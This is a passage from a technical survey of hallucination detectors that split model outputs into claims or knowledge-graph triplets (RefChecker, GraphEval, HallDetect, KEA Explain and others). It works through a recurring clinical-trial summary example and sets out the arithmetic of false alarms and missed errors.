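Inspecting explanations can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover an error that the checker missed. Thorat and colleagues tested more than 20 models, and all of them passed the same 60 flawed summaries. Most of these summaries contained information absent from the source, a wrong inference or a subtle change of meaning. Because none of the models flagged them, there was no reported error to inspect, and running another of these models would not have helped.

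The detector from the earlier example flagged 25 of 100 summaries and caught 15 of the 20 hallucinated ones. A reader who judged its explanations perfectly could dismiss all ten false alarms, which would raise precision from 60% to 100%. Recall would stay at 75%, because the detector never flagged the other five hallucinated summaries.

Inspection can even lower recall if some correct flags have wrong reasons. Suppose five of the 15 correct flags do. A reader who looks only at the explanations will dismiss those five, leaving only ten of the 20 hallucinated summaries flagged. To avoid this, the reader has to check the whole summary when the explanation is wrong.

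A checker can also explain why it passed a text, as FaithLens does for supported claims. If it quotes evidence for every part of the Harlow summary, a reader may notice that the passage cited for "because of the drug" gives the size of the fall but not its cause. But to find missed errors this way, someone has to read the evidence for every claim in every output that passed. Laban and colleagues found the same when they used GPT-4's explanations to look for mistakes in human labels. People could verify a specific error when GPT-4 stated one, but still had to do a full manual check when its verdict was "consistent".

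## Splitting the output into claims and triplets

An evaluator model may overlook a small error when it reads an output as a whole. One remedy is to split the output into claims and check each one separately. An extractor, normally a general language model, lists the claims as short sentences or triplets, and an evaluator model then compares each claim with the source. The source usually stays as ordinary text, although some methods also turn it into triplets.

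### What the extractor keeps and what it loses

A good extractor would turn the Harlow summary into six triplets.

| Triplet | Correct label |
|---|---|
| (Harlow clinic, tested, drug A) | Entailment |
| (trial, had, 120 patients) | Entailment |
| (pain in treated patients, fell by, 18%) | Entailment |
| (drug A, caused, fall in pain) | Neutral |
| (Dr Mensah, leads, trial) | Contradiction |
| (health ministry, will fund, larger study) | Neutral |

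The source supports three of the six claims, or 50%. An extractor can easily miss the false cause because the summary adds it in a short phrase at the end of a sentence about something else. It might reduce that sentence to (pain, fell by, 18%) and drop "because of the drug". The evaluator model would then not check the causal claim, and the score would rise to three of five, or 60%, even though the summary had not changed. The summary would still fail because of its other two errors, but it would have passed if the false cause had been its only error.

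Extraction can also create errors. Suppose a corrected summary states that Dr Mensah led the trial until June. An extractor that shortens this to (Dr Mensah, leads, trial) produces a false claim, and the evaluator model will flag the summary even though it is correct.

The extractor may also correct a mistake as it copies. Developers try to prevent this in the prompt. In their prompt for RefChecker, Hu and colleagues tell the extractor not to consider whether the text is true. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tell it to copy each claim exactly, even if the claim seems implausible. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, tell it to preserve negations, quantities, times and degrees of certainty. They also hide the source from the extractor so that the source cannot influence the claims it extracts.

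Hu and colleagues had people check the triplets from 30 responses. Precision, the share of extracted triplets that matched the response, was 98.2% for GPT-4 and 97.4% for Claude 2. Recall, the share of the response's claims that the extractor listed, was 92.2% for GPT-4 and 94.5% for Claude 2. If omissions were independent, an extractor with GPT-4's recall would miss at least one claim in 39% of six-claim summaries.

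Small models did worse at first. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a recall of 68% when GPT-4 Turbo graded its extraction. Training it on 10,000 responses, with triplets extracted by a larger model, raised its recall to 85%, close to Claude 2's 87% in the same test. The trained model took about a quarter of the time Claude 2 did.

Newer extractors rarely misstate a claim. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found only one that misrepresented the original response. Another 13 made sense only with the surrounding text, for example because of an unexplained "he". The researchers checked only claims that the extractor had listed, so these figures do not measure omissions like the lost "because of the drug".

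### RefChecker

RefChecker, developed mainly at Amazon, uses triplets because Hu and colleagues found looser phrases hard to define. Two people might divide the same sentence into different phrases, and the phrases might overlap, so one error could count twice. A triplet has a fixed form, which also makes it easier to show the extractor what to produce.

To test the idea, the researchers collected 2,100 responses from seven language models to 300 prompts, which they chose because models often hallucinate on them. A third of the prompts were questions with no source, a third came with passages from a web search, and a third came with a clean document to summarise or answer from. For the questions without a source, the checkers used a Wikipedia paragraph as evidence.

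Claude 2 extracted about 11,000 triplets from the responses, and six language-processing experts labelled each as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They also marked for removal any triplets that misrepresented the response. Two annotators labelled 23% of the triplets and agreed on 95% of those.

Hu and colleagues then ran seven evaluator models on whole responses, sentences, short phrases (which they call sub-sentences) and triplets. To compare these four levels of detail, they combined the results into one label per response. A response counted as a contradiction if any part was a contradiction, as neutral if no part was a contradiction but at least one was neutral, and otherwise as entailment. The table shows macro-F1 over the three labels. The Mistral row averages three small classifiers that read the model's hidden states.

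| Evaluator model | Whole response | Sentences | Sub-sentences | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa entailment model | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| Classifiers on Mistral | 46.1 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Hu and colleagues report that triplets scored 10 points higher than whole responses on average. In the detailed scores, the average lead is 7.7 points across all seven models and 9.9 without Claude 2. Smaller pieces did not always score higher, since sub-sentences scored below full sentences for every model. They attribute this partly to overlapping claims and poor extraction.

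Triplets helped the small models most. They raised AlignScore's score by 11.6 points but GPT-4's by only 2.9, and they lowered Claude 2's by 5.5. The comparison may also be biased towards triplets, because the experts labelled only triplets. The correct label for each response apparently came from its triplets, so a claim that Claude 2 failed to extract could not affect that label.

Claude 2 did badly as a checker because it relied on knowledge from its training, despite instructions not to. Of 2,622 triplets that people had labelled neutral, it classified 1,830 as contradictions, 566 as entailments and only 226 correctly as neutral. The 566 entailments are the most serious errors because they are hallucinations that passed the check.

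A further experiment supports this explanation. Hu and colleagues hid the part of the source relevant to a triplet, which should have made the correct label neutral. On triplets from GPT-3.5's responses to prompts with clean documents, the RoBERTa entailment model labelled 63% neutral, GPT-4 56% and Claude 2 only 13%. GPT-4 Turbo hid the text automatically, so some sources may still have contained clues. But all three checkers received the same edited texts, so leftover clues would not easily explain so large a gap.

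RefChecker can also report the share of unsupported claims in a response. With Claude 2 as the extractor and GPT-4 as the checker, this share correlated at 0.61 with the share based on human labels, for prompts with a clean document. The best of three earlier methods reached 0.40. Some of the difference may come from the models used, because two of the three earlier methods used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as their checker.

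Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the triplet format can be too rigid. For example, (Trump, president of, US) was true in 2018 and false in 2022, but the format has no place for the date. An extractor could fit a date into the relation, as in (Dr Mensah, led until June, trial), but the format does not require it. They also found anecdotal evidence that triplets handle errors of reasoning poorly, because each triplet covers only a small part of the text. The false cause in the Harlow summary is one such error.

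### GraphEval and GraphCorrect

Sansford and colleagues apply the same idea in GraphEval, with an entailment model as the checker. A single prompt takes the extractor through three steps:

1. Find the entities, such as drug A, Dr Mensah and the trial.
2. Find the different expressions that refer to the same entity, so that "the drug" and "drug A" become one.
3. State the relations between the entities as triplets.

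The second step helps each triplet make sense on its own. The prompt also includes an instruction not to split related information if that would change its meaning. In one example, "Italy had 3.6 times more cases of coronavirus than China" stays a single triplet. But another instruction is to discard any triplet that does not read as a sensible sentence, which could remove content that the evaluator model should check.

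The entailment model then compares each triplet with the source and returns a probability that the triplet is a hallucination. GraphEval flags the output if any triplet's probability exceeds 0.5. The triplets form a knowledge graph, but this check does not use the links between them.

Sansford and colleagues tested three entailment models on news summaries, using Claude 2 to extract the triplets. Each cell gives balanced accuracy for checking the whole summary, then for checking its triplets. The column headings give the average summary length.

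| Entailment model | SummEval (63 words) | QAGS-C (49 words) | QAGS-X (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM, early version | 66.0% / 71.5% | 63.5% / 72.2% | 75.5% / 75.2% |
| TRUE | 61.3% / 72.4% | 61.8% / 71.7% | 72.6% / 73.9% |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9% / 79.2% | 75.6% / 78.1% | 79.0% / 79.6% |

The average gain was 6.2 points, weighted by the number of summaries. There was almost no gain on the 18-word summaries, which probably contain too few facts for splitting to help. Sansford and colleagues add that extraction may lose fine details in a short sentence. TrueTeacher, the most accurate of the three on whole summaries, gained less on the longer summaries than the other two.

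Some of the gain may come from stricter flagging rather than better checking. Failing an output for one bad triplet produces more flags than checking the whole text once at the same threshold of 0.5. If the entailment models flagged too few whole summaries, lowering their threshold might have produced part of the same gain. Sansford and colleagues did not test this.

They also built GraphCorrect, which repairs the triplets that fail. A language model first uses the source to correct the failed triplet. In a separate step, the model receives both triplets and the original output, and replaces only the faulty information. In the Harlow summary, GraphCorrect could change (Dr Mensah, leads, trial) to (Dr Mensah, led until June, trial) and then edit one phrase. The source doesn't contain the information needed to correct the claim about the ministry's funding in this way.

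GraphCorrect appeared to fix 55% to 60% of the flagged SummEval summaries, compared with 49% to 53% when a single prompt was used to correct the whole summary. It also kept more of the original wording. However, the same detector flagged the summaries and judged the corrections, so a summary that still contained a hallucination would count as fixed if the detector missed it. Sansford and colleagues therefore recommend having people assess the corrections instead.

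### The cost of failing an output for one claim

RefChecker's comparison and GraphEval both reject an output if any of its claims fails, so the evaluator model's false alarms add up.

Suppose the evaluator model wrongly flags a supported claim with probability *a*. It correctly passes that claim with probability 1 − *a*. If its mistakes are independent, it passes all *n* claims of a faithful output with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance of wrongly flagging the output is therefore

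*false-alarm rate* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per claim and 20 claims, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| False alarms per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

To keep the false alarm rate on 20-claim outputs down to 5%, the evaluator model could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 390. Its mistakes tend to occur together, for instance when it misreads a passage that bears on several claims, so the true rate is lower than the formula gives. The rate still rises with the number of claims.

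The same effect makes the detector look better at catching errors. Suppose that 19 of the 20 claims are supported and one is hallucinated, and that the evaluator model misses a hallucinated claim with probability *m*. The output escapes only if the model misses that claim and raises no false alarm on the others, so

*chance of a flag* = 1 − *m*(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹

If *m* is 30% and *a* is 5%, the chance is 89%, although the model detects the real error only 70% of the time. The remaining 19 percentage points are cases where the model misses the error but wrongly flags at least one correct claim, so its verdict on the output is right for the wrong reason.

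Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a system that also flags an answer if one claim fails. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with the stronger open model GLM-4.7 for both stages, recall on 2,675 answers rose from 92.0% to 99.2%, but precision fell from 78.1% to 66.3%. On a different set of 408 answers, the same change raised recall from 71.8% to 98.3% and lowered precision only from 84.5% to 80.8%, so whether GLM-4.7 is an improvement depends on the material.

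### HallDetect and its asymmetric score

HallDetect, built by Oukelmoun and colleagues, is meant to run on one consumer graphics card. A compressed model of 7 to 9 billion parameters extracts up to ten claims as sentences, so any further claims go unchecked. An entailment model with 435 million parameters then checks each claim against the whole source and against the source divided into 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which takes at most 31 comparisons per claim.

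For each claim *c*, the program finds the chunk that supports it most strongly and, separately, the chunk that contradicts it most strongly. If *P*(E) and *P*(C) are the entailment model's probabilities of entailment and contradiction, and *k* is a chunk, then

*score*(*c*) = maxₖ *P*(E | *k*, *c*) − maxₖ *P*(C | *k*, *c*)

This addresses the earlier problem of a detector accepting a claim because page one supports it, even though page ten contradicts it. A neutral claim scores near zero because no chunk strongly supports or contradicts it.

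The program combines the scores of all *n* claims with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the *n*th root:

*hallucination score* = 1 − (*score*(*c*₁) × *score*(*c*₂) × … × *score*(*cₙ*))^(1/*n*)

HallDetect flags the output if the result is at least 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, the result is set to 1, so one claim with more evidence against it than for it is enough to flag the output, however well the source supports the rest.

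This rule can miss unsupported additions. In a version of the Harlow summary where the ministry's funding is the only error, the five supported claims might score 0.9 each. If the ministry claim scores −0.01, the summary gets a hallucination score of 1. If the claim scores 0.02, the hallucination score is 0.52, which is still enough for a flag. If the claim scores 0.1, the hallucination score drops to 0.38 and the summary passes, even though the source contains almost no support for the claim. A longer summary, with nine supported claims instead of five, passes even when the ministry claim scores only 0.02.

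On QAGS-C, HallDetect had an F1 of 0.73 to 0.77, depending on the extractor. The same entailment model applied once to the whole text had an F1 of 0.64. HallDetect caught at least 96% of the hallucinated summaries, compared with 52% for the whole-text check, but its precision was only 0.58 to 0.64, while the whole-text check's was 0.83. Roughly half of these summaries contain errors, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of nearly 0.7.

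The drawback of this strictness is clearer where errors are rarer. On TofuEval's meeting and interview summaries, the best version caught 94% of the hallucinations, but nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. On biomedical questions, HallDetect with one of its three extractors did worse than a simple measure of similarity between the source and the answer.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of splitting the output, because HallDetect, unlike the whole-text check, splits the source as well. Laban and colleagues had already shown that splitting the source alone can help an entailment model. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the most important next test is a comparison with MiniCheck.

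### Why the early gains may have shrunk

Later tests with stronger evaluator models showed much less benefit. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in their twelve data sets into smaller facts, typically two to four per claim. A claim passed only if all its facts did. The table shows the average macro-F1 for seven of the ten evaluator models tested.

| Evaluator model | Original claim | After splitting |
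|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| FactCG | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 85.9 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 86.6 |

Splitting the claims changed no model's average by more than half a point, but the extra checks multiplied the cost by two to four. Rewriting the claims to stand alone made even less difference. *MiniCheck* reported a similar result in 2024, with almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed effects on small detectors. Its developers advised against splitting claims until it clearly improved accuracy.

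AlignScore gained 11.6 points from splitting in RefChecker's test but only 0.5 in GraphEval's. The model was the same in both, so the difference must come from the tests. GPT-4's small gain in RefChecker's test and TrueTeacher's in GraphEval's could mean that better evaluator models no longer need splitting, but that wouldn't explain AlignScore's results.

The most likely cause is the length of the texts the models checked. RefChecker started from whole responses, some of them long, and GraphEval's gains came from summaries of about 50 words or more. Most of the inputs in Si and colleagues' test were already single sentences or claims, so they needed little further splitting. The exception was the news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, which usually have several sentences. On these, splitting raised the scores of nine of the ten models by 0.4 to 2.0 points and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's.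 Differences this small in one data set may be due to chance, but their direction fits the explanation. The measures also differed, since RefChecker's macro-F1 covered three labels and Si and colleagues' covered two.

Extracting triplets may also help newer small detectors less because of how they were trained. Triplets resemble the short texts used to train ordinary entailment models, but MiniCheck and FactCG were trained to check claims that combine several facts.

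Splitting also adds errors that can cancel its benefits. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies found that splitting improved final verdicts, while others found that it made them worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that the effect varies with input length and the evaluator model's strength. It also found that an evaluator model's confidence closely tracks its accuracy across claims of different sizes, so a developer could use confidence instead of human labels to choose how finely to split a text.

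An extractor trained for a particular evaluator model may also do better than a general prompt. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter extractor of this kind. Verdicts based on its claims had an average macro-F1 of 71.8% across six settings, higher than with any other extractor tested. It worked best with MiniCheck, the evaluator model it was trained for. The results also suggest that splitting too finely adds noise.

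The evidence supplied with each claim also affects accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared two ways of checking the parts of a claim. F1 rose by about six points on one data set when each part came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, F1 barely changed on that data set, and macro-F1 fell by nearly seven points on another. Those experiments concerned general fact-checking, but giving a judge the full source with every claim is similar to the second method. Splitting may therefore help more when the system also finds the relevant passage for each claim.

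Yu and colleagues' system compares each claim with overlapping windows of 25 source sentences, then with the full source, using the most relevant window as a hint. The second comparison is meant to catch claims whose evidence is spread across several windows. This step raised recall on the 408 answers from 65.5% to 71.8% and barely changed precision.

They also gave the same model, GPT-4o mini, a single prompt that asked for the hallucinated spans directly. The full system had an F1 of 0.776 for deciding which answers contained hallucinations, compared with 0.727 for the single prompt. For locating the hallucinated text, its span-F1 was 0.404, compared with 0.081. The full system therefore helped most with locating errors, because each claim kept a link to the sentence it came from.

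The size of that gap is probably partly due to the prompt or the model, because gpt-oss-120b did far better on Wikipedia material when Kovács and colleagues asked it for spans directly. The full system also often marked a whole sentence when only a few words were wrong, so about half of the text it marked in those 408 answers was not hallucinated.

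## Comparing a graph of the output with a graph of the source

RefChecker and GraphEval check triplets from the output against the source text. Other methods also turn the source into triplets, and a program looks for a counterpart to each output triplet in the source graph. If the extractor misses a fact in the source, a faithful claim about that fact has no counterpart in the graph and looks like a hallucination.

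### Matching the two Harlow graphs

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Extract triplets from both texts.
2. Align the names, so that different expressions for the same entity or relation count as one.
3. Match each output triplet with its closest counterpart in the source graph.
4. Score the matches and flag the output if the score is too low.

From the Harlow source, an extractor might produce nine triplets:

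- (Harlow clinic, gave, drug A)
- (drug A, went to, 60 patients)
- (Harlow clinic, gave, placebo)
- (placebo, went to, 60 others)
- (pain with drug A, fell by, 18%)
- (pain with placebo, fell by, 15%)
- (difference, was not, statistically significant)
- (Dr Mensah, led until June, trial)
- (larger study, was, planned)

Suppose the alignment step treats "tested" and "gave" as the same relation, and "pain in treated patients" and "pain with drug A" as the same entity.

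| Output triplet | Closest source triplet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (Harlow clinic, tested, drug A) | (Harlow clinic, gave, drug A) | Match |
| (trial, had, 120 patients) | (drug A, went to, 60 patients) | No match: false alarm |
| (pain in treated patients, fell by, 18%) | (pain with drug A, fell by, 18%) | Match |
| (drug A, caused, fall in pain) | (pain with drug A, fell by, 18%) | No match: real error |
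| (Dr Mensah, leads, trial) | (Dr Mensah, led until June, trial) | Depends on the alignment |
| (health ministry, will fund, larger study) | (larger study, was, planned) | No match: real error |

The source graph contains both groups of 60 in separate triplets, and a program that matches triplets one at a time cannot add the groups together. The extractor could include the total in the source graph, but it could not include every sum or inference that an output might contain.

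The result for Dr Mensah shows why alignment is difficult. If the program treats "leads" and "led until June" as the same relation, it misses the error. If it is strict enough to distinguish them, it may also treat "tested" and "gave" as different relations and raise another false alarm.

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, use a simple score for the last step. Entity grounding (*EG*) is the share of the output's entities that appear in the source graph, and relation preservation (*RP*) is the share of its relations that have a counterpart there. (Entities and relations from the user's question also count as grounded.) The combined score is

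*score* = α × *EG* + (1 − α) × *RP*

where α is typically about 0.7. The Harlow summary has ten entities. Seven of them appear in the source graph, and "120 patients", "fall in pain" and "health ministry" do not. If "leads" counts as a mismatch, two of the six relations have a counterpart, so the score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.59.

A summary containing only the first sentence, about the 120 patients, would be entirely faithful. But only three of its four entities and one of its two relations would match, so it would score 0.68. A threshold of 0.7 would reject both it and the full summary.

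### What the source graph loses

In *SocraticKG*, Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a document's facts remain after a language model turns it into a graph. They used 100 articles, each with 15 verified facts. For each fact, a program retrieved the most relevant part of the graph, and a language model judged whether that part supported the fact.

When triplets were extracted directly from the article, the graphs kept 66.5% of the facts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as the extractor and 86.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Choi and colleagues then had the extractor write who, what, when, where, why and how questions about the article, answer them, and extract triplets from the questions and answers. This raised the share of facts kept to 73.4% with Qwen and 96.3% with Claude.

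If the losses were independent, a faithful summary with six claims would have a 57% chance of containing at least one fact missing from the graph Claude extracted directly. With the question-and-answer method, the chance would be 20%. The real risk may be lower, because summaries tend to state main points, which an extractor is less likely to miss. Some of the measured losses may also come from retrieval or judging.

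*FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) compares summaries of product reviews with the reviews themselves, and it includes a false alarm of this kind. The summary of a necklace's reviews gave the pair (pendant, recommended), which had no close match among the pairs from the reviews. Anghinoni and Sanchez present the pair as something the summarising model added, but two of the eight reviews recommend the necklace, one of them "strongly".

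Leaving information out of the source graph can also hide errors. If the extractor shortens the Harlow source's last sentence to (Dr Mensah, led, trial), the graph omits that Dr Mensah left, so the false claim is more likely to match.

### FactGraph and graphs of meaning

An older system, *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022), compares a graph more directly with the text it came from. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and the relations between them. Sentences with the same meaning but different wording should have similar graphs.

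In one example, an article reports that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but the summary says that Trump said he will fire him. The article's graph contains the concept "consider" and the summary's does not, which points to the error.

FactGraph takes one summary sentence and the five source sentences most similar to it. A parser turns each sentence into a graph. One part of a small language model processes the graphs and another part processes the original texts. A classifier then uses both results to decide whether the source supports the summary sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the system on 8,667 human-labelled examples.

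| What the system used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Graphs only | 77.7% |
| Text only | 88.4% |
| Both | 91.2% |

Adding graphs to the text improved the score by 2.8 points, but graphs alone scored 10.7 points below text alone. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the text version uses the whole document, while the graph version uses only the selected sentences, and that these graphs leave out details such as verb tense. "Leads" and "led" would therefore look the same, although "until June" would still appear in the source graph. The comparison used only 300 development examples, so the 2.8-point gain is less certain than the 10.7-point gap.

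Measuring how much the graphs overlapped worked badly. Overlap had a correlation of at most 0.13 with a separate set of human judgments, compared with 0.35 for the trained classifier. The classifier had evidently learned which differences between the graphs matter, which a count of shared parts cannot capture.

### Matching by name, similarity or entailment

Newer methods use language models to extract the triplets and differ mainly in how they match them.

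HalluGraph requires matching entities to have the same type and text, apart from minor differences in form. Noël and colleagues tested it on 1,100 synthetic questions and answers about leases and court opinions. They created hallucinations by changing names, for example from one company to another, or by adding contradictions such as inconsistent calculations. HalluGraph had an AUROC of 0.94 on leases and 0.84 on court opinions, compared with 0.92 and 0.69 for an ordinary entailment model.

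Most of that performance came from looking up names. Entity grounding alone had an AUROC of 0.87, relation preservation alone 0.65, and the two combined 0.89. Swapped names are easy to catch this way because the false name is usually absent from the source. But if the source says that the tenant must pay the landlord and the answer reverses them, both names are in the source, so only the weaker relation check can catch the error.

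The method also needs enough entities to compare. On TruthfulQA, a set of short general questions, more than 70% of the examples produced empty or nearly empty graphs, and AUROC fell to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On leases with convoluted clauses, AUROC was about 0.85, which Noël and colleagues attribute to entities the extractor missed.

Matching by similarity allows for different wording. FactSim converts each pair, such as (car, fast), into a list of numbers called an embedding, and compares embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. If *s*₁ to *s*_N are the source pairs and *o*₁ to *o*_M the output pairs, then

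*consistency* = (1/*M*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *sim*(*s*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ)

*coverage* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *sim*(*s*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ)

The final score is the harmonic mean of consistency, which falls when the output adds something to the source, and coverage, which falls when it omits something. A short but faithful summary can therefore score badly, so the score doesn't measure hallucination alone.

Embeddings have trouble telling opposites apart because opposites occur in similar contexts. Compared with "the car is fast", "the car is quick" scored 0.84 and "the car is slow" scored 0.76, so only a threshold in the narrow range between those scores would accept "quick" and reject "slow". Anghinoni and Sanchez tested FactSim on invented sentences like these and on human ratings of the relevance, coherence, sentiment and readability of review summaries. Neither test measures how well FactSim detects labelled hallucinations.

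FactAlign (Rashad et al., 2024) combines similarity with entailment. According to *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025), it compares every output triplet with every source triplet, which would take 54 comparisons for the Harlow example. It marks output triplets with low similarity as hallucinations, then uses an entailment model's contradiction score to separate distortions of the source from unsupported additions. If the contradiction score is used only at this second stage, a false triplet that closely resembles a true one could pass the similarity check and never be tested for contradiction.

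FactAlign's graphs also cover only named entities, such as people, places and organisations. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations* that this can lose more abstract information. In the Harlow summary, "fall in pain" is not a named entity, so the graph might leave out the false cause.

GraphEval+, from *Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025), gives entailment a larger role. It extends GraphEval by extracting triplets from the source as well as the output. For each output triplet, the system finds the most similar source triplets and gives only those to the entailment model. This shortens the model's input. It could also help with the example of the 120 patients, if the selected triplets include both groups of 60 and the model can add the two numbers.

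| Method on SummEval, all using HHEM | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole summary against the source text | 66.0% |
| GraphEval: output triplets against the source text | 71.5% |
| GraphEval+: output triplets against source triplets | 53.0% |
| Single sentences, with references resolved | 67.0% |
| The same, with one sentence of context on each side | 70.0% |

GraphEval+ did little better than guessing, probably in part because it counts every failed extraction as a hallucination, as Agrawal acknowledges. Its score therefore does not measure how well the matching itself worked. The sentence-based methods were more accurate and took about 30 minutes instead of eight hours.

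A general language model can also compare the two sets. *Open Information Extraction for Fact-Checking Large Language Models* (Osmanaj, 2025) gave GPT-4o all the output triplets and source triplets in one prompt, splitting long lists where necessary. The model could combine several source triplets to support one claim. In one illustration, the source states that a hormone activates a receptor, the receptor regulates a protein, and the protein induces fat metabolism. Together, these support the claim that the hormone's signalling induces fat metabolism.

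Osmanaj's best prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on triplets from biomedical answers, compared with 62% for RefChecker's prompt, which used the source text. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this gap does not show that triplets are better evidence than text. Osmanaj's method scored only 70% with a plainer prompt. The best prompt gave similar results on two other sets of questions, so its advantage was not limited to the data used to compare the prompts.

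The test may still not reveal the main weakness of a source graph. Osmanaj describes generating the test answers from the source's triplets, so a fact that the extractor had lost would be unlikely to appear in an answer and cause a false alarm. The errors were artificial, and GPT-4o caught 85% of the changes of detail and about 90% of the fabrications. The best prompt also required numbers to match exactly or follow straightforwardly, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o would accept the 120 patients.

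### Comparing whole graphs with a kernel

These methods all match triplets individually or in small groups, whereas KEA Explain, by Haskins and Adams, compares whole graphs. A language model extracts triplets from both texts. The program keeps the source triplet most similar to each output triplet and discards the rest of the source graph. It then groups entity and relation names with similar embeddings and gives each group one label.

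The program compares the resulting graphs with a graph kernel, a function that takes two graphs and returns a number for how similar they are. KEA Explain uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which works in rounds. In round 0, each node has its own label. In every later round, each node gets a new label made from its current label and those of its neighbours, so labels gradually describe larger parts of the graph. If *c*ᵢ(*G*, ℓ) is the number of nodes in graph *G* with label ℓ in round *i*, the kernel for *h* rounds after round 0 is

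*k*(*G*, *G*′) = Σᵢ₌₀ʰ Σ_ℓ *c*ᵢ(*G*, ℓ) × *c*ᵢ(*G*′, ℓ)

A common way to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1 is to divide it by √(*k*(*G*, *G*) × *k*(*G*′, *G*′)).

This example uses a graph with only the claim about Dr Mensah. The formula counts node labels, so the relation is a node too.

| Round | Source labels | Output labels | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dr Mensah; led until June; trial | Dr Mensah; leads; trial | 2 |
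| 1 | Dr Mensah + led until June; led until June + Dr Mensah and trial; trial + led until June | Dr Mensah + leads; leads + Dr Mensah and trial; trial + leads | 0 |

After round 1, every label includes the differing relation or is next to it, so the two graphs share no labels in later rounds either. KEA Explain uses five rounds after round 0. The graphs share two labels in total, while each shares 18 with itself (three in each of six rounds), so the similarity is 2/18, or 0.11. But if the grouping step gives "leads" and "led until June" the same label, the similarity is 1 and the comparison doesn't detect the error.

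One error also lowers the score less in a larger graph. Suppose the summary has five other triplets that match perfectly and share no entities with this one or each other. The similarity is then (5 × 18 + 2) / (6 × 18), or 0.85. GraphEval would reject an output for one failed triplet, but the kernel could easily pass this one. If the triplets do share entities, the mismatch spreads to neighbouring labels and lowers the score further. The kernel therefore accounts for context, as Haskins and Adams intended, but the effect of an error depends on its position in the graph as well as its seriousness.

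| Method | SummEval | QAGS-C |
|---|---|---|
| KEA Explain | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| GraphEval with HHEM | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| GraphEval with TRUE | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GraphEval with TrueTeacher | 79.2% | 78.1% |

KEA Explain's balanced accuracy is lower than that of GraphEval with TrueTeacher on both data sets, and it is probably overstated, because Haskins and Adams chose the similarity threshold that gave the best result on each benchmark (0.15 for SummEval and 0.5 for QAGS-C). GraphEval used 0.5 throughout. Even with the tuned threshold, only 27.6% of KEA Explain's flags on SummEval were correct.

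In another test, Haskins and Adams compared biographies with facts from the public database Wikidata and reported an F1 of 0.841. Hallucinations made up 73% of the examples, so flagging every example as a hallucination would have given an F1 of 0.844. Balanced accuracy was 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Explanations from mismatched triplets

To explain a flag, KEA Explain looks for pairs of triplets in which two parts agree and the third differs, such as (France, capital, Rome) and (France, capital city, Paris). It works out which relations to add or remove, and a language model turns these changes into an explanation. For the Harlow summary, this could produce the useful explanation that Dr Mensah led the trial only until June. The ministry's funding has no such counterpart, so KEA Explain would have no pair to use in explaining that error.

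Haskins and Adams evaluated explanations for 20 flawed SummEval summaries on accuracy, trustworthiness, detail and completeness. Ratings averaged 4.85 out of 5 for the least consistent summaries, 4.15 for the middle group and 3.15 for those with the subtlest errors. Ratings for detail fell the most. Haskins and Adams suspect that subtle errors less often produce a conflicting pair to guide the explanation. The sample is small, but the pattern is unwelcome because people need the most help with errors that are hard to see.

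One published explanation is right that the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his wrist, not his neck. Its other objection, that the summary places him at the Kensington Oval when he was preparing for a match in Barbados, is doubtful because the Kensington Oval is a cricket ground in Barbados.

### Transparency, repeatability and inherited errors

Agrawal argues that graph methods allow deterministic comparison and greater transparency, and Noël and colleagues promise a full audit trail. Both claims have some basis. A matching program with fixed rules returns the same result every time it compares the same two graphs. A reviewer can also see that (trial, had, 120 patients) failed to match, check the source and dismiss the flag.

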